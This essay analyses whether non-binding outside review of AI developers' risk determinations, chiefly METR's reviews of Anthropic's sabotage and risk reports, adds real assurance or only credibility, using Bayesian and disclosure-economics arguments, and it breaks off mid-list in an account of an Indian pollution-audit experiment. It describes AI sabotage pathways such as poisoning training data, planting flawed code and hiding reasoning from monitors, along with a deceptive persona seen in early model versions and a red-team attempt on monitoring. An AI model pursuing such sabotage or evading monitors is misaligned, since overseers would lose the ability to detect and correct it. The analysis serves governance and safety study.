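# Does non-binding external review of AI risk determinations add assurance or only credibility?

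## What is external review of a risk determination, and what makes it non-binding?

In an external review of a risk determination, people outside an AI company examine the company's formal conclusion about how dangerous one of its models is. Frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, decide for themselves whether a model has become dangerous enough to need special safeguards and whether the safeguards they have built are good enough. Some now show the evidence to outside experts, who can comment on it. The review is non-binding because the developer may proceed whatever the reviewer says.

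Most of the detailed public reviews concern one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and come from one reviewer, METR. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though they give it access and a significant amount of free model time.

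The practice is recent. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had piloted informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies but did not yet have formal arrangements for them. By October 2025, it was publicly commenting on a developer's whole argument about one risk, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### Frameworks, thresholds and determinations

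A developer's decisions about dangerous models start from its safety framework, which is its own published policy on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. The framework lists the capabilities the developer counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) reported in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published one by May 2025. Developers can change their frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and had reached its ninth version by July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). It describes the policy as voluntary.

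A threshold is a level of capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

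"Doubling" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as good, for a combined ninefold gain. Because gains multiply from year to year, a doubled pace would bring a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year. Applying this definition still requires someone to estimate what the baseline would have been without AI's help, and how much of the speed-up came from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

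Developers commonly use their thresholds in a process that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes as having two stages. The developer first assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A risk determination is the formal conclusion of a risk assessment. It states that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, that the safeguards are sufficient, or that the remaining risk is at a given level. The developer presents its evidence and argument in a risk report, and the report's final conclusion is called its bottom line.

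In February 2026, for example, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but conceded that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published an argument about sabotage, the *Sabotage Risk Report*. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic concluded in the report that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions, meaning actions against its developers' intentions, was "very low but not negligible".

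Anthropic reached the phrase by arguing from four claims, not by measuring that risk as one measures a failure rate. It claimed that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals; that its tests had found no sign of such goals in this model; that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests; and that the model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do much harm under the monitoring in place. Anthropic did not consider any one of the first three claims enough to rule out such goals. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found several of the claims supporting it weak. Newer reports have more parts. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misalignment alone has eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims.

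A determination about a threshold can also differ from a determination about risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Some determinations do not concern a particular model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-assisted research met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

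### From draft to publication

Suppose Anthropic's staff conclude, under the rules of July 2026, that the risk from some later model is "very low but not negligible". Specialists inside the company assess the risk and draft the report. Colleagues then criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the drafters may revise it. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. In November 2026 that officer was Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Under the policy, these two people make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it.

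The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body of the company, learn of the decision afterwards. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

The public comes last and reads a redacted version, from which the company has removed some passages. Anthropic permits redactions for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. It commits to disclosing every redaction and showing the full text to at least 200 employees. Redactions make it harder for outside readers to check the conclusion, which may depend on a removed claim, such as one about training methods. A reviewer who receives the private version can examine material the public can't see and comment on whether the redactions were reasonable.

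Anthropic usually asks trusted external experts to comment on the report while it is still a draft. A formal external review comes later. The reviewer receives the private version of the report at about the same time as the board, then publishes a commentary on whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risk. Anthropic commits to commissioning such a review only in limited circumstances and otherwise treats it as a practice it is working toward.

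An embedded evaluator is the external reviewer closest to the work, with continuing, employee-like access inside the developer. Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

None of these outsiders has a vote. The chief executive and the scaling officer receive "any available external feedback" along with the report, but they may approve the report without any feedback and may reject whatever feedback they receive. Timing can also make a review non-binding. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 before it published the sabotage report, and the public had been using the model for weeks by the time METR's review appeared on 12 March.

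A reviewer can only try to persuade others, either the executives, if the comments arrive early enough, or the board, the trust, the company's employees or the public. Persuading the public requires publication, which the developer may also control through publication review, the right to read a review before release and to ask for changes, cut passages or block it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had held the right to veto their review for METR or to redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

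A developer could make external review binding on itself without a law requiring it. For reviews of whether a company follows its own framework, Homewood and colleagues describe a range of responses to a bad finding, from no delay to delaying certain actions until the company fixes the problem. A comparable rule for risk determinations would require the developer to hold a release until the reviewer agreed. Anthropic's procedure for approving risk reports does not include this requirement.

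### Testing, auditing and licensing

External review differs from testing a model, though people often speak of them as the same thing. A tester runs the model, gives it tasks and tries to get past its safeguards, while a reviewer starts from the developer's evidence and checks whether the conclusion follows. METR does both. METR's list of its work includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and a three-week attempt by one staff member to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, which turned up several new vulnerabilities. The same list includes reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports. METR also produces assessments that don't review a developer's report, such as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic.

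Review and testing each miss problems that the other can find. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer of the developer's reasoning can notice that the developer has treated an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or has picked data that suit its case. But the reviewer works from documents that describe how safeguards should operate, and may never learn that one of them fails in practice. A tester may find that failure without knowing the company's argument for releasing the model. The two methods can overlap, since a reviewer with enough access can rerun some of the developer's tests to confirm the results.

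An audit of compliance has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether the company did what its policy or the law required. Homewood and colleagues call the voluntary kind a compliance review and keep "audit" mostly for legal obligations and more formal procedures. They separate both from a review of whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate to the risk. Anthropic commissions a compliance review about once a year and limits it to procedure. A company can follow every step and still reach a wrong conclusion, or break a rule without affecting safety. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own deadline. An auditor would record the delay as a breach, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model was dangerous.

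An audit also needs definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, thinks companies do not make structured, standard claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, a reviewer of a determination about this risk is giving an expert opinion rather than a certification.

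Unlike all of these, a licensing regulator can refuse permission, and the developer must then stop. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal of this kind that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in late November 2026. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block a commercial release, or even training and use inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate, a determination that developers still make themselves under non-binding review.

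### Assurance and credibility

Assurance is justified confidence that a determination is correct. It depends on checks that would probably have exposed any error. Credibility is the confidence, justified or not, that an audience places in the determination.

The claim about Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates how assurance and credibility can change independently. A reviewer could have spent two months searching Anthropic's internal records for the kind of sabotage that the company's tests might have missed, found none, and reported this only to the trust. Assurance would then have risen, because the reviewer would probably have found any serious error, but the public would have trusted the claim no more than before because it would not have known about the review. If a famous institute had instead read the public version in an afternoon, checked no facts, and issued a one-line endorsement that newspapers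 repeated, credibility would have risen. Assurance would not have, since the institute would have endorsed an unsound report just as readily.

Anthropic has expressed both aims in its writing about review. In its policy, the company wants reviewers' judgements "to carry significant weight in the eyes of the public" and of its own employees, which is a hope about credibility. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, which would make errors easier to find. A good review could serve both aims. But Homewood and colleagues, who favour outside reviews of compliance, warn that an inaccurate one can create a false sense of security.

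Defenders of non-binding review argue that capable outsiders with access to the private evidence will find errors, and that the developer will correct them because it must answer the reviewers in public. On this view, the reviewers' agreement is a good reason to trust a determination. Critics argue that when the developer chooses the reviewer, supplies its information and may ignore its findings, the review mainly adds credibility to decisions the developer has already made, so public trust increases more than is justified.

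## How could a review with no power to block a decision improve it, and how could it mislead?

A reviewer without a veto can still change a decision, possibly even before the review begins. Staff who know that outsiders will examine their work may prepare it more carefully, but their managers may instead look for a lenient reviewer. Whether review adds assurance or only credibility depends largely on which response prevails.

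Few writers hold either position without qualification. Homewood and colleagues argue in detail for voluntary outside review, but only of compliance, which is usually easier for a reviewer to judge than whether a model is dangerous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to verify developers' safety claims, with far more access and independence than most have now, so both sides can use their arguments. On the sceptical side, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, prefer external audits to internal ones but think external auditors need credible standards set by an independent board.

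### How review could improve a decision

Anthropic claimed that its model could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and in October 2025 METR objected that Anthropic had not made clear how complex a task had to be. A researcher who expects such an objection has a reason to define the word, or run another test, before an outsider sees the draft. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Brundage and colleagues think companies may invest in stronger safeguards earlier in development if they expect an independent review.

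Staff can prepare for the reviewer without making the model any safer. Manheim and colleagues warn that people who see auditing as adversarial or superfluous may fix as little as they can or even deceive the auditor. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, legal trouble or losing high pay, and that a model's release could act as a shared reward for silence. They suggest anonymous reporting channels, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the 2025 sabotage report or the documents behind it. That was a sensible question, but the answer would come from the company even if a company had suppressed a complaint.

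Defenders also expect reviewers to find errors that staff missed. Members of a close team can talk themselves out of their doubts, and people whose employer wants to ship a model may feel pressure to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders bring scepticism and wider expertise, and are less influenced by the company's commercial incentives. Their main evidence is that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But those testers examined the models themselves, so the example supports outside scrutiny in general more than the review of a written argument.

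METR's 2025 review shows more clearly what a reviewer of arguments can do. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions the case depended on and asked the company to confirm them. METR followed up in writing and in interviews on points such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model. For each main claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed.

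METR could catch bad inferences or missing evidence in Anthropic's case, but it had to rely on the company for many facts and could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and count this review among the first to reach the lowest. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

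This limit weakens the argument for review less than it might seem. A company can reach a wrong conclusion in good faith, by overlooking a possibility or reading its own data carelessly, and a reviewer can find such mistakes if the company provides honest documents. The review is much less useful to readers who suspect the company of lying.

The prospect of published disagreement may also discourage a developer from claiming too much. Suppose the evidence supports calling a risk "low", but the drafters would like to write "very low". They lose nothing by doing so if nobody outside can contradict them. But if a reviewer may publish a rebuttal, they risk a public correction from an organisation that their company chose and cannot easily dismiss as hostile.

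Reviewers don't need the power to enforce anything for this to work. Manheim and colleagues, although critical of voluntary schemes, think an auditor's task is to establish what is true and make it common knowledge. They compare it to a financial audit, where an auditor who reports that a firm's debts exceed its assets has done the job, and others decide what to do about the debts. They also want standard-setting bodies to define tests that models must pass before development or release continues, so someone other than the auditor could still stop a dangerous project.

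Supporters of Anthropic's February 2026 policy argue that softer consequences can make a company more willing to admit risks. Under the previous policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic saw this as a perverse incentive not to admit it. The new policy dropped the commitment to pause and introduced risk reports. Similarly, if a reviewer's objection automatically stopped a release, staff would have more reason to hide the weak points in their evidence, so a reviewer who can only comment may hear about more of them.

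A critic can answer that the fault lies in letting the company decide what the reviewer sees. A regulator with legal power to demand documents might both learn of the weak points and block a release. Consequences that don't block a release may also be too weak. Williams and Freund expect that a report from Anthropic admitting unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would provoke a weaker reaction than breaking a promise to pause would have. A developer can also protect itself from correction by making vaguer claims. For example, "very low but not negligible" is hard to refute without a number attached.

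Finally, a review gives other people a second opinion to act on. According to Homewood and colleagues, these people include directors, bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and employees on unrelated projects who know little about how their colleagues handle safety. Rival developers could also use the information, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released. Reliable evidence that a competitor had safeguards in place might reduce the pressure to rush. Brundage and colleagues add customers, government buyers and insurers, few of whom could assess a frontier model themselves.

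A non-binding review has no effect if its recipients don't act on it or never ask for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report and had not used it. He wrote that he would at least do so next time if he were a trustee. Anthropic can arrange reviews without the trust, so the trustees' inaction did not prevent outside scrutiny. But trustees who don't commission a review have less control over what the reviewer investigates, and they are among the few people who could press the executives on the findings.

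### How review could mislead

Sceptics first object that a developer can get a favourable review without corrupting anyone, by inviting reviewers who already share its view of the danger. Those reviewers will agree sincerely, but they might have agreed with a weaker report too. Money and access can also influence reviewers once they are chosen. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients and may have a conflict of interest if they sell the same client other services, including model evaluations. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. METR takes no payment from AI companies, which removes the most obvious form of this problem, but it needs their continued goodwill to see anything confidential, as Brundage and colleagues say of evaluators in general.

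Reputation also gives auditors a reason to be strict. Companies usually want respected auditors, as Homewood and colleagues observe, and an auditor who approves everything will lose that respect. The circle of reviewers may be small and familiar simply because few organisations understand frontier models well enough to judge a risk report. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic says that broader external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist for the purpose. They reply that Anthropic could help to create some, for example by committing in advance to work with them. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised an independent review only if a model met a very high bar for capability and the company judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Otherwise, Williams and Freund wrote, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

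A developer can also influence a review's conclusion by choosing the question. If a company asks whether its evidence supports its claims, a competent reviewer may say yes without mentioning a danger that the claims leave out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own criteria and examine the whole organisation, because a judgement that is sound for one component may be wrong for the system around it.

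METR's reviews suggest that a good reviewer can partly look beyond the developer's framing. In the 2025 report, Anthropic divided sabotage into nine pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models or planting hidden flaws in code. METR considered whether low risk on all nine would show that overall sabotage risk was low, and agreed that it would. When it reviewed a different report in 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for leaving a possibility out of its argument. Still, a reviewer hired to assess one section has less time and information to assess dangers that belong in another.

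Brundage and colleagues write that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts the public cannot read. A company might let a review arrive too late to affect a release. It could also publish only the favorable reviews, which would mislead readers even if every reviewer was honest. Manheim and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but they want those agreements made public so that readers know what an auditor may be unable to mention.

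The two sides disagree most sharply about errors that a developer corrects in private. Defenders think a reviewer who gets a mistake in a draft fixed has improved the report. Manheim and colleagues regard a quiet fix as a failure of auditing, because the public never learns that the company made the mistake. A developer may also come to rely on auditors to find its faults, which makes the audit a stage of product development instead of a check on it. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report the failures they find, even those the company fixes before release.

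Both concerns seem right, and a reviewer can address both by publishing a record of the changes. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It posted one review of the report as first received and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see both the original faults and the effect of the corrections. A company that could block such a record could still use reviewers to improve its case in private.

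Once a review is published, the developer can cite it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that an inadequate audit provides false assurance, lets the company claim credit, and creates a "permission structure" around a badly designed system. It calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. Manheim and colleagues use the similar term "safety-washing", but they apply it most directly to internal audits done without broad outside input. For external audits, they worry that industry will control the standards. Even a careful review can mislead people who misunderstand its purpose. Brundage and colleagues point to an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less.

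A reviewer can state the limits of a review prominently, which helps people who read it but does little for those who hear only that independent experts agreed. This problem remains even if an author cannot be responsible for every careless reader.

Some sceptics also fear that voluntary review will delay enforceable laws. Manheim and colleagues say that companies are pre-empting regulation with voluntary frameworks that offer an "illusion of responsibility" while excluding regulators and the public. They describe Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Models as an attempt to avoid regulatory scrutiny, and say that OpenAI's network of outside testers undermines independent testing. Legislators who believe that outsiders are already checking the most dangerous models may see less need to give a public agency the power to stop those models.

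Yet voluntary practice has sometimes led to law. Williams and Freund say that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues expect early habits of access and disclosure to affect what regulators can realistically demand later. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed giving regulators the power to block releases, which counts against the view that the company uses review only to keep regulators away. But if lawmakers copy voluntary practice, they may also leave reviewers without a veto. The history of the frameworks makes it less plausible that voluntary schemes always prevent regulation, but we cannot tell from it whether the resulting laws are stronger or weaker than they would otherwise have been.

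### What would count as evidence

METR's May 2026 review shows why one case can seem to support both accounts. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating it completely.

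METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. But it accepted that the risk was very low because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

A defender of the review can point out that the reviewer found a factual error and a gap in the argument, published an unfavourable verdict, and expected the company to revise its text. But the model had already been on sale for about three months, and the overall conclusion still held. It held partly because of evidence that was available only because Anthropic had already released the model. If the risk had been high, waiting for public reports to reveal it would have been dangerous.

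If a developer's conclusion is unchanged after a review, that is only weak evidence about whether the review improved the decision. The developer may have been right from the start, or may have corrected its mistakes beforehand because it knew the review was coming. A reviewer's agreement is less reassuring the more likely that reviewer would have been to endorse an unsound report. It is more informative to look at what happens when a reviewer finds a serious problem.

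METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect it. If review improves decisions, and developers are sometimes badly wrong, reviewers should occasionally find critical issues and developers should act on them. If review mainly adds credibility, most published objections should be ones the company can accept by editing a paragraph.

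| What to look at | If review improves decisions | If review mainly adds credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after a review | Some developers change a risk rating, a safeguard or a release plan | Developers change wording and add caveats, but keep their conclusions and plans |
| Unfavourable reviews | Reviewers sometimes publish disagreement with the bottom line | Published criticism rarely goes beyond the supporting argument |
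| Timing | Reviewers comment while executives can still change course | Reviewers usually comment after release |
| Errors fixed in private | Readers can find out what the reviewer objected to and what the company changed | Readers see only the corrected report |
| Choice of reviewer | Developers invite critical reviewers back and give them more access | Critical reviewers lose access or developers replace them |
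| Use of the result | Developers mention the objections along with the agreement | Developers mention the agreement and leave out the objections |
| Binding oversight | Lawmakers build on voluntary reviews and add enforcement | Companies cite voluntary reviews as a reason not to legislate |

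## How much should a reviewer's agreement change a reader's mind?

Suppose a developer concludes that the risk from its new model is very low, and an outside reviewer examines the evidence and agrees. How much more confident a reader should become depends on how likely the reviewer would have been to agree if the developer had been wrong. The agreement is good evidence if the reviewer would probably have objected in that case, but tells the reader almost nothing if the reviewer would have agreed anyway.

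A reader can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to calculate how far to revise a belief after seeing new evidence, based on how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false.

### What one agreement is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for reviews of AI risk. A reader thinks a determination is 90% likely to be sound, meaning that its conclusion is correct. The reviewer endorses 95% of sound determinations, because even a good reviewer sometimes objects to a correct conclusion. The reviewer also endorses 40% of unsound determinations, and this percentage is the reviewer's false-agreement rate.

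Among 1,000 determinations like this one, 900 would be sound and 100 unsound. The reviewer would endorse 855 of the sound ones and 40 of the unsound ones, so an endorsement lowers the chance that a determination is unsound from 10% to about 4.5% (40 of 895). The reviewer would object to the remaining 45 sound determinations and 60 unsound ones, so an objection raises that chance to about 57% (60 of 105).

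An objection changes the reader's mind much more than an agreement does. The reviewer in this example agrees nine times out of ten, so the reader already expected agreement.

With a false-agreement rate of 90%, the reviewer endorses 855 sound determinations and 90 unsound ones. Agreement then lowers the chance that a determination is unsound only from 10% to about 9.5%, even if the reviewer is honest, clever and hard-working.

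The same calculation is quicker with odds. The reader starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the determination is sound and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of agreement if the determination is sound divided by the probability of agreement if it is not. For the better reviewer this is 95/40, or about 2.4, and the odds rise to about 21 to 1. For the worse one it is 95/90, or about 1.06, and the odds rise to 9.5 to 1. The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" when it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A neutral signal should not change beliefs, so if a reviewer endorsed 95% of both sound and unsound determinations, the reader's odds should stay at 9 to 1.

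For a reviewer's agreement to lower the chance that a determination is unsound from 10% to 1%, the reviewer must agree with fewer than about 9% of unsound determinations. That is a demanding standard for a reviewer who depends on the company for most of the facts.

A reader's confidence after the review also depends on their confidence before it. A reader who distrusts the developer and gives the determination only a 50% chance of being sound will still think there is about a 30% chance it is unsound after the better reviewer agrees. So a trusting reader and a suspicious one can read the same review, reason correctly, and end up with very different levels of confidence.

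A single false-agreement rate also hides how much the rate varies between kinds of error. Suppose half of all unsound determinations contain a reasoning mistake that a careful reviewer can spot in the text, and the reviewer misses only 20% of these. The other half rest on a false statement of fact that the reviewer has no way to check, and the reviewer endorses 95% of those. After an agreement, the chance of unsoundness is about 6%, and more than four-fifths of that remaining risk comes from false facts. A second reviewer with the same documents would add little, because they couldn't check those facts either.

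### Choosing which agreement to show

A developer that consults several reviewers can make a weak case look better by publishing only the reviews it likes. Suppose it consults three reviewers, each with the 40% false-agreement rate, who make mistakes independently, and it publishes one review that agrees. At least one of the three will almost certainly agree if the determination is sound, but there is a 78% chance that at least one will agree if it is unsound. A reader who knows how the developer chose the review should therefore put the chance of unsoundness at about 8%, only slightly below the 10% they began with.

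A reader who doesn't know about the other two reviewers will settle on 4.5%. The gap between that and 8% is credibility without assurance, and the developer has produced it without anyone writing anything false. The gap can be far larger in particular cases, as these illustrative figures show.

| How many of the three reviewers agreed | Chance of unsoundness if the developer publishes all three reviews | Chance a reader would assume after seeing one agreement and not knowing of the others |
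|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Two | 19% | 4.5% |
| One | 87% | 4.5% |

The top row also shows that a developer with a sound case would be much more persuasive if it published three independent reviews that agreed with it, rather than only one. The three agreements would be less persuasive if all the reviewers had read the same documents and shared the same assumptions, because they would tend to miss the same things. If they always made identical mistakes, three agreements would be no more persuasive than one.

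Choosing a lenient reviewer at the outset has a similar effect, but a reader can't correct for it by counting reviews. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, warns that developers who pick favourable auditors may create "an unjustified public perception" of a model's risks. In the terms used here, the public assumes a false-agreement rate of 40% when the real rate is closer to 90%.

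### What a veto does

Some developers have the right to block publication of a review. Anthropic had this right over METR's review of its case on misalignment. Suppose a developer consults one reviewer, publishes the review if it is favourable and blocks it if it is not. A reader who sees an honest agreement should believe just what they would have believed without the veto, because the veto hides objections but doesn't create agreements. Out of 1,000 reviewed determinations, the public still sees 855 endorsements of sound ones and 40 of unsound ones.

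When developers can block objections, silence is hard to interpret. If readers know that a review took place and that the developer blocks every objection, they should treat silence as an objection and put the chance of unsoundness at 57%. But they may not know whether there was a review. Suppose developers commission reviews for only 200 of the 1,000 determinations, chosen without regard to soundness. The reviewers object to 21 of these, 12 of which are unsound, and the developers block all 21 reviews. Readers can't tell those 21 from the 800 determinations that nobody reviewed. A reader who hears nothing should therefore put the chance of unsoundness at about 11%, barely above the original 10%, so a developer loses almost nothing by suppressing a bad review.

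A veto may also affect what reviewers write, since a reviewer who expects a blunt objection to go unpublished may write a milder one to get it published. If the reviewer turned half of all objections into qualified agreements, the false-agreement rate would rise from 40% to 70%, and a published agreement would lower the chance that the determination is unsound only to about 7%. This could happen even if the developer never used its veto. So readers can't tell from the absence of redactions in METR's review whether the reviewers held something back, though METR's reputation gave them a reason not to. Readers can partly protect themselves by reading the objections in the text as well as the verdict.

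### Why silence is not always bad news

An argument from economics should make all this less worrying. Around 1980, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who can hide information will reveal all of it, because buyers will assume the worst about anything hidden.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product, but he can't lie, perhaps because a buyer could check by trying the product. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible, so she infers that anything he leaves out is unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything.

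Suppose that every developer gets an outside review that grades its determination from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), that each grade is equally common, and that each developer decides whether to publish its grade. If nobody published, readers would assume that a silent developer had the average grade of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then publish to show that they had done better. The remaining silent developers would have an average grade of 2, so those with a 3 would publish as well. That would lower the average among the silent to 1.5, so those with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and readers would infer their grade from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

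If the argument applied to AI, a developer's veto over publication would hardly matter, because readers would treat a missing review as a bad one.

The argument depends on conditions that AI reviews often don't meet. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) set out two of them: disclosure must cost nothing, and the market must know that the manager always has information to disclose. Milgrom states that his buyer can tell when the seller is concealing something, so the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a risk report usually can't do that. If a company has never announced a review, they can't see that anything is missing.

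Suppose that only half of 100 developers get a review, and that readers can't tell which half. The 50 without a review have nothing to publish, and their determinations would have averaged a 3. Among the 50 with a review, ten have each grade from 1 to 5. If the 20 developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, readers see 70 silent developers whose average grade would be about 2.6. A developer with a 2 now gains by staying silent, because readers will assume its grade is about 2.6, while a developer with a 3 still gains by publishing. Unravelling therefore stops before the developers with a 1 or a 2 publish, and readers can't distinguish them from the developers that never had a review.

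In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not harm the business. In the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith presents Dye's model, along with later work by Jung and Kwon, as the case in which a firm may or may not have information to disclose.

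A developer could also have a legitimate reason to withhold a favourable review, which might contain trade secrets or details that would help someone get past a frontier model's safeguards. The more often developers withhold favourable reviews for such reasons, the less readers can infer when a review isn't published.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports his most favourable data, and a buyer who understands this assumes everything he left out is no better than the worst item he reported. A company that quotes three sentences from a long review is in the salesman's position, but few readers will be as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer.

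Developers could meet the main condition with fairly little effort by announcing each review when they commission it, along with the reviewer's name and the expected completion date. If that date passed without a review, readers would know one was missing. A reviewer could make the same announcement if its contract allowed it to disclose that the review existed.

### How often auditors agree when they shouldn't

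Researchers have measured false agreement in environmental auditing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there that could cause serious pollution had needed an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

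The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping some measurements.

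The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the audit rules for those plants in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
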